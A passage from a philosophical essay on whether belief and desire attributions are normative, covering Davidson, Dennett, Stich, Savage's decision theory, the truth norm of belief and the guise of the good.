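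Dennett argues for assuming full rationality. Unless we suppose that a system believes whatever follows from its other beliefs, he says, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and then we can't predict anything. He also resists building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief. That would be like adding a rule to chess that a legal game may contain up to a certain number of illegal moves.

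The comparison with chess supports a strict standard of rationality, since an illegal move is still illegal no matter how many the player has made, but it doesn't support assuming that people meet that standard. The beginner who slid her bishop along a row was still playing chess, and we can say so without relaxing the rule about bishops. Similarly, we can say that someone has beliefs despite her errors without treating any of those errors as acceptable.

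Dennett has also suggested that evolution makes the assumption safe, because natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once after eating a berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, make an objection that matters more for claim (1). If evolution has made our beliefs mostly true, that is a fact about our history, and an attributor could rely on it without approving of anything, just as he relies on the fact that cats see well in the dark.

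### Two bets on the rain

Suppose someone pays 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains tomorrow. She then pays 80 cents for another ticket that is worth $1 if it does not rain. Exactly one will pay, so she has spent $1.10 to get $1 and will lose 10 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

On one interpretation, her prices are a guide to her credences, or degrees of belief. If she cares only about the money, and small sums matter to her in proportion to their size, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents to her when her credence in rain is 0.3. So her credence in rain is at least 0.3, and her credence in no rain is at least 0.8. These add up to at least 1.1, but the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, so on this interpretation her credences are incoherent.

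But she may enjoy betting. If her credences are 0.25 and 0.75, and the fun of each bet is worth 5 cents to her, then the tickets are worth 30 and 80 cents to her, which is what she paid. Or she may have made a mistake, such as reading the second price as 60 cents. Or the forecast may have improved between the two purchases, lowering her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.2, so that each price was fair when she paid it.

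We can't tell from the two purchases which of these is right, and charity is a poor guide if it favours whatever makes her most rational. An interpreter who invented enough tastes and slips could explain away any incoherence. To get more evidence, he might offer her a choice between a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry and a ticket that pays $1 if he draws a white ball from a bag in which 78 of the 100 balls are white. Both tickets are bets, so the fun of betting should make no difference. If her credence in dry weather is 0.8, she will choose the weather ticket, and if it is 0.75, she will choose the bag ticket.

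This test assumes that she prefers a better chance of a dollar to a worse one. So even an interpreter who concludes that her credences are incoherent has to assume some coherence in her other attitudes. The example supports Davidson's view that irrationality is intelligible only against a background of rationality. But the interpreter needs to assume only that she does prefer the better chance, not that she ought to.

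### What Savage's theorem adds

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out how much an interpreter could learn from choices in ideal circumstances. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he treats an act as having a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. Buying the first ticket, for instance, gains 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 cents if it doesn't. Savage laid down several axioms about a person's preferences among acts. One is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*. Another is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome when some event happens, a person's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is.

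Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the greater expected utility. For an act *f* with outcome *o*₁ if event *E*₁ happens, *o*₂ if *E*₂ happens, and so on, this is

EU(*f*) = *P*(*E*₁)*u*(*o*₁) + *P*(*E*₂)*u*(*o*₂) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ)*u*(*o*ₙ).

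The theorem bears on Davidson's premise that behaviour fits many combinations of attitudes. If we knew all of someone's preferences and they satisfied the axioms, only one set of credences would fit them. This result depends on strong assumptions. The preferences must cover a vast range of acts, most of which nobody will ever be offered, and an outcome must be worth the same to the person in every state, so that a dollar is as useful to her in the rain as in the sun. The interpreter must also assume that she is maximising expected utility rather than following another rule that would lead to the same choices.

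No set of credences makes sense of both ticket purchases if the buyer cares only about money and doesn't change her mind. In buying the first ticket, she ranks that gamble at least as high as keeping her money. In buying the second, she ranks a certain loss of 10 cents at least as high as the gamble. If her preferences are transitive, she therefore ranks losing 10 cents at least as high as losing nothing. An interpreter can avoid this conclusion by describing the outcome more fully, as losing 10 cents after an enjoyable afternoon. He could also say that the house hunter distinguishes having the large house when the medium one was available from having the large house when the medium one wasn't. But if he may draw such distinctions wherever he likes, the axioms will fit any behaviour and he will learn nothing from them. He could count only the differences that it would be reasonable to care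 about, but then he is using a norm again. Or he could count only the differences that affect the person's choices elsewhere, and whether they do is a matter of fact.

We can read the axioms either as a description of somebody's preferences or as a demand on them. If her preferences are intransitive, the axioms don't fit her on the first reading, and she has done something wrong on the second. The theorem is true on either reading, because it concerns only what follows if the preferences satisfy the axioms. When the economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with two choices between gambles, Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle. He thought it over, decided that he had made an error and changed one of his answers. The axiom had been false as a description of his preferences, but he accepted it as a demand on them. An interpreter who uses the theorem to discover credences needs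 the axioms only as a description, as does a researcher who tests whether a language model's choices are transitive.

Davidson knew this way of measuring attitudes from experience. Suppes, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, recalls that the two of them ran several experiments on decision making together, though their views of psychology later diverged. Davidson came to compare attributing attitudes with measuring length. We can assign numbers to lengths only because "longer than" is transitive, and he thought we can attribute preferences only if they are transitive too. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, replies that Thomas Schwartz worked out a way of deriving choices from intransitive preferences, which makes it possible to explain what people with such preferences do. The house hunter's answers are an informal example. She has told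 us which house she will take from each pair and from all three, so we can predict her choice even though her preferences are circular.

### Explaining people who reason badly

Fodor and Lepore deny that prediction requires us to assume anything close to full rationality. Someone who believes *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, might go on to believe *q* only 87 per cent of the time, and it would still be useful to know what she believes. We can even make predictions from people's failures. If a chess player regularly falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, we can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning.

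They conclude from such cases that if there is a law that people in one mental state go on to another, we can use it to predict them whether or not the transition is rational. We can also rely on such laws when people do behave rationally. Someone who expects tomorrow's newspaper assumes that the newsboy intends to deliver it and that people usually do what they intend, but has probably never asked whether delivering newspapers is a rational choice for the boy.

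Davidson could answer that we have to identify the mental states before we can apply any law to them. We say the chess player falls for forks because we assume that he wants to keep his pieces and knows how a knight moves, and we assume this because it makes sense of most of his other moves. If he moved at random, we would have no reason to say that he had overlooked anything. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this appeal to a background of rationality, and object that nobody has shown the background to be necessary. It does seem necessary in this example. But Fodor and Lepore could accept that people are in fact rational enough for us to interpret them without committing an attributor to approving of how people reason.

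Fodor and Lepore also consider the suggestion that beliefs are mostly true by definition. If so, they say, perhaps people have "shmeliefs" instead, which are just like beliefs except that they are not mostly true by definition. We could explain and predict people equally well by their shmeliefs, so the definition would have established very little. This is a good reply to an argument from the meaning of "belief". It is less effective against Davidson's argument about Tahiti, which concerns what gives a state its content and would apply to shmeliefs as well. To resist that argument, one has to deny that the content of a belief depends on its relations to other beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore think one can.

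Stich finds departures from rationality in ordinary explanations of behaviour. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. We might explain why an astronaut set his controls wrongly by saying that he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Stich argues that someone who took Dennett's idealised notion of belief literally would have to give up such explanations, because an ideally rational system never forgets what it knows or makes mistakes in arithmetic.

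Stich agrees, however, that some failures make us doubt an attribution, and he explains why with two employees at a factory that exploded. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that entailed an equation any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But showing that the data entailed it required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the explosion. We readily accept that Oscar did not believe the equation. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashed. He says that he remembered it and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We don't believe him, and we start to look for a hidden motive.

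Logic alone does not explain the difference, because both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from premises they had. Stich explains it by saying that we can imagine ourselves making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. When we attribute a belief, he thinks, we compare the subject's state with one of our own, and the comparison fails if her pattern of inference is too different from ours. The standard is what we are like, including our faults. This explains, without appeal to an ideal, why attribution fails in extreme cases, and it doesn't require us to approve of our own habits. A gambler who knows that he always expects his luck to turn can recognise the same expectation in a friend and think both of them foolish for having it.

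Grüne-Yanoff offers three explanations that seem to succeed although the reasoning they ascribe is bad. The first concerns an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. They laid out four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They asked people which cards they needed to turn over to check the statement that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would refute the statement. Most people turned over only the A. We can explain this by supposing that they infer "even" from "A" but fail to infer "not A" from "not even". The second example is a wishful thinker who denies that something has happened, although it is in plain view, because she believes it would lead to something she hates. The third is a historical study of villages in southern Germany, where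 many mothers did not breastfeed because their neighbours did not. Many infants died as a result, and evidence of the danger was available in other villages.

According to Grüne-Yanoff, a good explanation must make an action intelligible, which is different from making it rational. It does this by attributing to the agent a general rule of inference that leads from her attitudes to what she did. The rule may be a bad one, but it mustn't allow her to infer everything. He illustrates this with "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented. From any sentence *p*, one may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from that one may infer *q*. Someone who reasoned with tonk could get from any belief to any other, so the rule would fit whatever she did and explain nothing. This requirement applies to anyone giving an explanation, even of the tides, and it implies nothing about how the agent ought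 to think.

The examples do not show that attribution could do without rationality. The people who left the 3 card unturned had understood the instructions and drawn the right conclusion about the A card, and we assume both when we diagnose their mistake. Grüne-Yanoff himself says that it is meaningless to attribute to someone the belief that *A* and the belief that not-*A* at the same time. If he is right, then by the argument that norms must be breakable, this limit on attribution is a condition of having those beliefs rather than a norm.

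### Using a norm and endorsing it

Part of the disagreement is about what "normative" means. In *Resisting normativism in psychology*, Rey (2007) rejects normativism, which he takes to be the view that any adequate theory of states such as belief and desire involves considerations of value that are not essential to the natural sciences. On this view, finding out whether someone thinks that fish sleep involves judging the person's goodness or rationality, but finding out whether fish sleep requires no such judgement.

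In *The Normativity of Intentionality*, Yoo distinguishes several things Davidson might have meant by the normative element in attributions. On Yoo's reading, Davidson held that attitudes are open to rational criticism, that we use norms to criticise and advise one another, that rational relations help to determine what a person's attitudes are, and that interpreters must apply the norms by which they themselves think. Yoo points out that Davidson considered and rejected the idea that attributing an attitude is a way of praising or blaming someone for it. We can say that Max believes we should always help the poor and add "How noble!", but that is a separate remark, and we usually don't make one.

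The last of these might still seem to imply endorsement. A spectator at a chess tournament can predict a grandmaster's next move by working out which move is best, without caring who wins or thinking chess worth playing. An atheist can use a religion's rules to predict where a believer will be on a holy day. Both use a norm they may not endorse. But they can ignore chess or religion, whereas they can't stop reasoning, and they have to trust their own reasoning to predict anyone.

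An interpreter has to trust his own reasoning, but so does an astronomer. According to Davidson, interpretation is special because the interpreter also uses norms to describe how the subject thinks. For this purpose he can use a pattern of inference that he regards as faulty, as Stich did with the boy's arithmetic and as the chess player's opponent does in setting up another fork. If he did this for all of the subject's thinking at once, he could no longer say what she thinks. So he will himself follow most of the patterns he uses to describe her, but he uses them because they fit her.

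*Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a norm's categorisation scheme from its force-maker. An interpreter who uses decision theory to sort choices into coherent and incoherent ones needs its categories, but not whatever would make it binding on the person who chooses. The paper argues that Davidson's theory is therefore not really normative. Montminy (2002), in *Normativité et irréductibilité du mental*, also separates Davidson's conclusions from his talk of norms. Montminy agrees with Davidson that mental concepts are not reducible to physical ones, but thinks this is explained by holism and the flexibility of interpretation, not by the normative character of mental concepts.

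These objections count against claim (1), but not against the weaker normativism that Laurier describes, which requires normative content but not normative force. He notes that "X requires you to do this" implies that you ought to do it only if X is a genuine authority, that is, only if you ought to do what X says. An interpreter can therefore say that decision theory requires the ticket buyer to refuse the second ticket, and leave open whether decision theory has any authority over her. His judgement contains a normative concept but doesn't imply that she ought to refuse.

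Laurier thinks that if attributions of belief are normative in this way, they still pose a difficulty for philosophers who hope to explain the mind in purely natural terms. These philosophers would have to explain what "ought" means even where it occurs only inside a larger claim, such as "If she ought to refuse the ticket, she has made a mistake". An attributor would need to grasp a normative concept, much as someone reporting an illegal move needs to know what the rules forbid, but he could grasp it without thinking that the rules give anyone a reason to obey them.

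## Belief and the standard of truth

An attributor can report that the neighbour believes the shop is open without approving of any norm, but the belief itself may still be subject to one. This is claim (2), and the norm philosophers most often propose is truth. Many of them start from Bernard Williams's 1973 remark that belief "aims at truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains the phrase by placing belief between imagining and knowing. You can imagine that snow is black without anything being wrong with what you imagine. You can also believe it, but then something is wrong with your belief, because it is false. You can't know it, because nobody can know a falsehood.

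### What "aims at truth" might mean

Taken literally, the phrase "belief aims at truth" means that believers have a goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares believing with concealing, which also requires an aim. Putting a present under the bed is concealing it only if you do it so that somebody won't find it. J. David Velleman once tried to derive the standard of truth from an aim of this kind. On this account, believing that the shop is open means regarding this as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true, so a false belief fails because it doesn't achieve that aim. The standard would not be mysterious, since whether someone has an aim is an ordinary psychological fact.

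*Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) explains why Velleman gave up this derivation. Many beliefs come from perception, without the believer having any goal. The neighbour glances across the street, sees the light and believes that the shop is open. To cover her case, "aiming" has to include regulation by any mechanism that tracks the truth, whether or not the believer intends it. But how a mechanism regulates something doesn't determine how that thing ought to turn out. A thermostat may keep a room at 12 degrees when the room ought to be warmer.

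Shah and Velleman therefore make the norm part of the concept of belief. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the shop is open also regards this as true, in a sense, but she keeps the assumption only as long as it is useful. On their view, to think of a state as a belief is to think that it responds to evidence in ways that tend towards truth, and also to apply to it the standard of being correct if and only if it is true. Applying this standard, for them, goes beyond describing the state. Suppose a philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some chances of refutation, and it also spurs him to work harder. According to Shah and Velleman, no fact settles whether it is a belief or a useful fantasy, so he has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth.

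This reading restores part of claim (1), because anyone who applies the standard to another person's state is disposed to approve or disapprove of that state by the standard. But Shah and Velleman allow that the normative part of the concept becomes less prominent when people explain behaviour, and that "belief" then just picks out states that respond to evidence in the right way. That use of the concept is enough for a cynic who only wants to know whether the neighbour will go to the shop.

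Ralph Wedgwood instead places the norm in the nature of belief itself. A norm could be essential to belief even if people can think about beliefs without thinking of the norm, just as people understood what water was long before they knew that it was H₂O. He models the norm on the rules of a game. On his view, which is the most direct form of claim (2), nothing is a belief unless it is correct if true and incorrect if false, just as nothing is a move in chess unless the rules apply to it.

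### Whether to believe it and whether it is so

The main argument that the concept of belief contains a norm starts from how people work out what to believe. Suppose a friend tells the neighbour that the shop has closed for good. She wonders whether to believe him, and answers by considering whether the shop has closed. She may ask herself how he would know, or whether she saw a delivery on Monday, but she does not consider how much she would miss the place. If she were instead wondering whether to assume that it had closed, in order to plan her week, the truth would not settle the matter, because she might sensibly assume it had closed while thinking that unlikely.

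Shah and Velleman call this feature of belief transparency, because someone who asks whether to believe something ends up asking whether it is true. In *How Truth Governs Belief*, Shah (2003) stresses that there is no step between the two questions. The neighbour doesn't need the further premise that it is good to believe truths to get from "The shop has closed" to believing it, as she would if truth were a goal she could take up or drop.

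One possible explanation is that she has no choice, since beliefs respond to evidence and anyone who wants to end up with a belief must therefore look at the evidence. Shah and Velleman reply with a dilemma about how strict this response must be. It can't exclude everything except evidence, because wishful thinking influences some beliefs. But if it is loose enough to admit wishes, the neighbour could give some weight to how much she would miss the shop and still expect to end up with a belief, and she gives that no weight. They conclude that her concept of belief explains why. By asking whether to believe her friend, she has already applied the standard of truth to whatever she ends up with. Wishes can still influence the many beliefs that people form without asking whether to believe something.

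Schnurr questions whether such deliberation is always transparent and whether belief is the only attitude for which it is. Suppose someone offers the neighbour a fortune to believe that the shop is on the moon. She may well wonder whether to see a hypnotist, and the location of the shop won't settle that. Defenders of transparency can answer that she is wondering what to do, not what to believe. The doubt about other attitudes is harder to answer. A quiz contestant who wonders whether to guess Canberra will think about whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and she can guess it without believing it.

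### Ought and may

A norm of truth also needs an exact statement. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, object to both halves of the obvious formulation, that you ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. The first half, that you ought to believe whatever is true, would require you to believe infinitely many things, including truths too complicated for any human mind. The second half, that you ought to believe something only if it is true, prohibits nothing, because it implies only that you have no obligation to believe a false proposition.

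Suppose that a lawn has an even number of blades of grass. On the "ought" version, everyone ought to believe that it does. Now suppose that the shop's window is lit and the sign on the door reads "Open", but the owner has gone home and forgotten about both. The neighbour, on excellent evidence, believes that the shop is open. On the "ought" version it is not the case that she ought to believe this, but it does not follow that she ought not to. The principle does imply that she ought to believe that the shop is *not* open, since that is true. But this relies on the half of the principle that requires omniscience, and it rules out her actual belief only if she also ought not to believe both things at once.

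Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, replies that the problem is the word "ought". Calling a sideways rook move correct in chess means that you may make it, not that you should. But you ought not to make an incorrect move. So Whiting proposes that you may believe a proposition if and only if it is true. You may then believe that the number of blades is even, or have no opinion about it. The neighbour ought not to believe that the shop is open, however good her evidence.

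According to Whiting, truths too complicated to believe are not a problem for this version, since "you may believe it" means only that it is not the case that you ought not to believe it. Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that a problem like the one about "ought" remains. Another puzzle is that a proposition such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" may be true, but becomes false as soon as anyone believes it. The permission to believe it therefore disappears when someone uses it. Whiting admits that such a permission is fishy, but points out that one can always comply with the norm by not believing the proposition. He also offers a version restricted to propositions that someone can believe truly.

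The verdict on the neighbour is harder to accept, since she did everything one could ask of her. *Contextualism and the truth norm* presents a related objection using the case of Bernard, whose glass contains petrol. If he has no way of knowing what is in the glass, the truth can't guide him, so some philosophers infer that the norm of belief must be rationality, which can guide him. Whiting responds by keeping both kinds of assessment. The neighbour's belief is incorrect but rational, whereas someone who correctly guesses the number of blades has a correct but irrational belief. On this view, norms about evidence are instructions for avoiding falsehood.

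Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, offers a similar reply on behalf of his opponents. As Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have objected, a person can apply the norm of truth to a question only after making up her mind about it, when it is too late for the norm to guide her. But she can follow directives derived from that norm, such as believing something only if her informants are experts, without first knowing the answer.

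Whiting's version lacks something that the argument from transparency needs. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, object that being permitted to believe something doesn't settle that one will believe it. When the neighbour discovers that the shop has closed, she doesn't feel free to choose whether to believe it. The "ought" version would explain this, but it demands omniscience.

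*Should I believe all the truths?* (Greenberg 2018) takes up a norm from Conor McHugh that does better on both counts. If you believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement about a proposition, you ought to believe it if and only if it is true. People who have never wondered whether the number of blades of grass on the lawn is even are under no obligation, and someone who has raised the question ought to believe the true answer. But a careful person who raises it may see that she can't count the blades and suspend judgement. If the number is even, she ought to believe that it is, so she violates the norm by being careful. None of these formulations gives normativists everything they want, but Whiting's seems to state best what is wrong with a false belief.

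### Correct or merely accurate

All these formulations assume that "correct" concerns what one ought to or may believe, but the word might only mean "accurate". Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to maps by which we steer. A map that shows a bridge where there isn't one is inaccurate, and we may call it incorrect, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to redraw it, since it may have been drawn for a novel. Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, points out that if "correct" only meant "true", a norm of correct belief would be trivial.

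Papineau accepts this meaning of "incorrect" but denies that belief has any norms of its own. In his view, people often ought to get things right, but for reasons that also apply to other activities. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, and nobody infers from the latter that driving has its own kind of normativity. Other reasons are personal, such as his wanting to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. Where no moral, personal or aesthetic value is at stake, he thinks there is nothing wrong with a false belief, for example about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria or the number of blades of grass on his lawn.

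In one of Papineau's cases, a false belief does some good. John has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. He feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test that would show that he does. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong if his ignorance makes no practical difference to anybody. Someone who thinks that John has committed a specifically epistemic offence must explain how much distress would outweigh it, and Papineau doubts that the question makes sense.

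We might still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move the best one. If you don't care about winning, and winning would badly upset your opponent, it may be false that you ought to make the best move. The comparison is less damaging to normativists than it looks, because which move is best is a matter of strategy, not of the rules. A player who moves his queen like a knight makes an illegal move whether or not he cares about winning. Normativists can say the same about John's belief. Papineau can ask what reason the rule gives anyone, but that is question (4), and claim (2) doesn't depend on the answer.

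Papineau argues that normativists can't stop there. He could agree that believers always ought to pursue the truth, if it turned out that morality required it. To disagree with him without merely contradicting him, normativists have to explain why the norm is built into belief, and he thinks they can do this only by holding that believers must be sensitive to the norm. He then imagines "schmelievers", whose inner states respond to perception and guide action exactly as beliefs do. Their society has no general requirement that these states be true, and no schmeliever feels bound by one. Papineau says that a schmeliever who is wrong about the blades of grass has not violated any norm.

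The example is more effective against claim (3) than against claim (2). Most of us would call the schmelievers' states beliefs and say that the one about the grass is mistaken. If so, sensitivity to a norm isn't necessary for belief, but a false belief still fails by some standard. Papineau himself suggests that this standard comes from the function of belief. A desire's function is to bring about some result, such as food. Beliefs have no such result of their own, and their function is to help select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active, which requires accurate information. He insists that a function is not a prescription. Natural selection has given people hormones that make them aggressive towards competitors, but it doesn't follow that they ought to be aggressive.

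Papineau also uses function to give another explanation of transparency. He allows that people may be unable to avoid matching their beliefs to their evidence, because they evolved that way, but he compares this with blinking. If something flies towards your eye, you can't help blinking, even if you have bet a large sum that you won't and so ought not to.

Schnurr doubts that the comparison with games suits belief at all. A footballer is offside partly because of where he stands and partly because of the rules, whereas a liquid is boiling entirely because of its physical state. Schnurr finds it more natural to group belief with boiling than with promises, tennis serves and offside positions, which belong to social practices. In her thesis, she argues that normativism draws the line between beliefs and other states in the wrong place, and that it provides the wrong norm, one that condemns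 things it shouldn't and fails to condemn things it should.

A norm that helps to define belief could fail to condemn extreme cases. Suppose that a state has to be guided by the norm of truth to some degree in order to be a belief. Then a bigot whose conviction ignores the truth completely doesn't have a belief, so he escapes the norm's criticism, while a bigot who ignored the truth less could still be criticized. Schnurr wants a norm of belief that nobody can opt out of, and argues that a norm rooted in the nature of the mind can't be one. The bigot is a problem for any view that requires guidance, but not for a view on which the standard applies because of what beliefs are for, since a conviction can fail completely to do what it is for.

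### Delusions, wishes and bees

Flores argues in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* that anyone who believes something must have the capacity to rationally update that belief in response to evidence about it. This condition is meant to cover the hard cases. The argument begins with what the concept of belief is for. Among other things, people use it to pick out attitudes they can change by offering evidence, as opposed to bullying or distraction. For this purpose, evidence doesn't have to work every time, but something in the attitude must make offering it reasonable.

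Someone can have a capacity that they are prevented from exercising, as a good swimmer in handcuffs still knows how to swim. Flores says that in such cases something masks the capacity, and explains wishful belief in the same way. Suppose a father is sure that his son has stopped gambling and leaves the bank statements unopened. His wish affects which evidence he gets and what he attends to, but if he opened a statement by accident, he might change his mind at once. Imagining is different. Flores describes someone who imagines a tropical holiday while marking papers at home. She keeps imagining it even though she has decisive evidence that she isn't on holiday and nothing interferes with her response to that evidence.

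Masking also offers a way out of Shah and Velleman's dilemma. They assumed that if wishes can influence beliefs at all, someone deliberating about what to believe could give those wishes weight. But on Flores's model, wishes shape the evidence that reaches the capacity, and the capacity doesn't respond to the wishes as evidence. The father may leave the envelope shut because of his hope, but the thought "It would be nice if he had stopped" does nothing to convince him that it is true. So transparency and wishful thinking can coexist without a norm in the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman could reply that this explains only why the father can't use his hope as a reason, and not why it seems irrelevant to him. That may be so, but theirs is no longer the only explanation available.

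Clinical delusions are the most resistant convictions psychologists study, and Flores argues that they too are beliefs. Patients go to great lengths to avoid evidence against their delusions, which would be pointless if the evidence could have no effect. Many also abandon their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment in which they examine such evidence. The success of therapy is the stronger argument, because people also avoid evidence that would merely upset them. But it shows only that the patients who recover had the capacity to respond to evidence. In those who never recover, a masked capacity may look the same from outside as a missing one. Flores agrees that the two are hard to tell apart, but expects psychologists to find out which patients have the capacity.

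Some animals pass the test more easily. Bees seem to keep something like a map of their surroundings, and they update it when another bee's dance indicates where there is pollen. Caterpillars find food by following the light up trees, but when experimenters put a lamp at the bottom of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve. More light in one eye slows the legs on that side, so the caterpillar turns towards the light. It has no view about which way is up that new information could correct.

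If bees have beliefs, belief can't require an intention to get things right, or sensitivity to a norm. The concept of belief can still include a norm, because the attributor has the concept and the bee doesn't need it. A norm can also be part of the nature of the state, provided that it applies to the bee without the bee having to do anything about it. Flores makes a much weaker claim, that a capacity succeeds when it does what it is for, so a belief that responds badly to evidence has failed in the way that a faulty heart has. This kind of function doesn't imply an obligation. Flores remarks that if the function of a murderer were to murder, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to murder.

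The least convincing part of the account is its treatment of attitudes that no evidence could shift. Suppose a woman is certain that her dead brother is alive. She lays a place for him at dinner, tells people that he is coming and counts him when working out how much food to buy, and she is incapable of revising any of this. Flores would say that she does not believe it, while admitting that many people's intuitions differ. Flores argues that calling it a belief would falsely suggest that there is some point in arguing with her, and that vivid fantasies can also guide action. But it is more natural to say that she has a belief and that there is no point in arguing with her. Flores mentions a weaker view that fits her better, on which belief typically responds to evidence but need not do so in every case.

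### The bishop's move and the aim of checkmate

A father who is trying to lose a chess game to his daughter is still bound by the rule that bishops move diagonally. Beliefs are likewise held to the standard of truth, whatever the believer wants or cares about. John's false beliefs about his health are incorrect even though he has no use for the truth about it, and false beliefs about the blades of grass are incorrect even though nobody cares about them.

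In one respect, though, truth is more like checkmate, because care doesn't guarantee it. A player can see whether a bishop has moved diagonally, so with care he can always follow that rule, but he may still lose the game. Similarly, the neighbour looked at the lights and the sign, and her belief was still false. She can, however, follow the requirement to believe in line with her evidence, much as a player follows the rule about bishops.

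González de Prado makes a related distinction in *The Rules and Aims of Inquiry*, treating epistemic norms as rules of correctness within a game and norms of inquiry as advice that depends on the game's aims. A belief can then be correct without advancing the inquiry, just as a move can be legal but bad. For example, someone who spends an afternoon counting blades of grass may form a well-founded belief that was not worth the time.

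A mind's general tendency to respond to evidence has the same role in belief as the players' aim of checkmate has in chess. If none of a creature's states responded to evidence, it would not have beliefs, even if some of those states happened to match the facts, just as the Ruritanian priest was not playing chess. But the father who tries to lose is still playing. Similarly, the conviction of the woman who lays a place for her brother still counts as a belief, since most of her other convictions respond to evidence in the usual way.

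Unlike the rule about bishops, the standard for a bee's map doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. The map is inaccurate if the pollen is elsewhere, and given what the map is for, this is a failure. But it would be odd to add that the bee ought not to have such a map. Flores suggests that an "ought" of this kind applies only to those whom it makes sense to praise for complying or blame for not complying. The neighbour is such a person. Once she has seen the shutters, we can tell her that she shouldn't still think the shop is open, and she can ask herself whether to believe it.

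## Desire and valuing

We can tell the neighbour to give up her belief once she has seen the shutters, but we wouldn't tell her to stop wanting milk. So an unsatisfied desire isn't mistaken in the way a false belief is, and if claim (2) holds for desire, the norm must be something other than satisfaction. Some philosophers look for it in the goodness of what people want, and others in the connection between wanting an end and wanting the means. Claim (3) is more plausible for valuing, because someone who values a thing usually has a view about how she ought to treat it.

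### A definition without a norm

In 1984 Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief in terms of each other, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). On his account, someone desires that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if her beliefs were true. She believes that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p* and her other beliefs were true. The neighbour's walk to the closed shop won't get her any milk, but it would if the shop were open, as she believes, so it still counts as a sign that she wants milk. Timothy Schroeder, who rejects this kind of view, calls it the standard theory of desire.

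The definition mentions truth, but it doesn't imply that anyone ought to believe truths or satisfy desires. Suppose again that the neighbour says she wants milk but stays at home although nothing is in her way. If she never shows any tendency to get milk, by Stalnaker's definition she doesn't want it. If she stays at home only this once, her disposition has failed to show itself, as when a dry match doesn't light. The definition doesn't imply that she has done something wrong in either case.

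The definition is too broad. The neighbour knows that walking to the shop wears out her shoes, so she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to wear them out if her beliefs were true. But she doesn't want worn shoes. We could also require her behaviour to adjust to the result. If the shop moved, she would change her route, but if a smoother pavement spared her shoes, she wouldn't look for a rougher one. This requirement doesn't introduce a norm either.

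The definition also has trouble with desires that nobody can act on, such as wanting it to have been sunny at last year's wedding. On the theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call hedonic, someone desires *p* if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that *p*. This theory covers the wedding case and also uses no normative concepts. They also mention philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, who think that desire directs attention. For Scanlon, the neighbour's desire for milk keeps drawing her attention to what seem to be reasons for having some, such as how much better her tea would taste. Unlike the others, his account uses a normative concept, that of a reason.

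### Seeing something as good

Scanlon's idea is close to an old thesis called the guise of the good, that to desire something is to see it as good in some way. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he can't tell us what would be good about having one, we begin to doubt that we have understood him. The thesis would give normativists the standard they need. A desire would be mistaken if its object were not good, just as a belief is mistaken if its content is not true. If milk makes the neighbour ill, her desire for it might then be incorrect even when the shop is open and she gets it.

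Warren Quinn and Gary Watson gave the two standard counterexamples. Quinn described a man who turns on any radio he finds turned off. By Stalnaker's definition he wants the radio on, but he isn't hoping to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about having it on. Watson described a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face, but doesn't think that this would be good.

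Defenders of the thesis can deny that the man with the radios has a desire at all. Quinn used the case to argue that a mere disposition to do something gives nobody a reason to do it, and one might go further and say that the man has only a compulsion, like a tic. But a tic doesn't respond to information. If this man would cross the house on hearing that there was a silent radio upstairs, and fetch a battery if it had none, we can't explain what he does without saying that he wants the radio on. Refusing to call this a desire only because he sees nothing good in having the radio on would assume the thesis.

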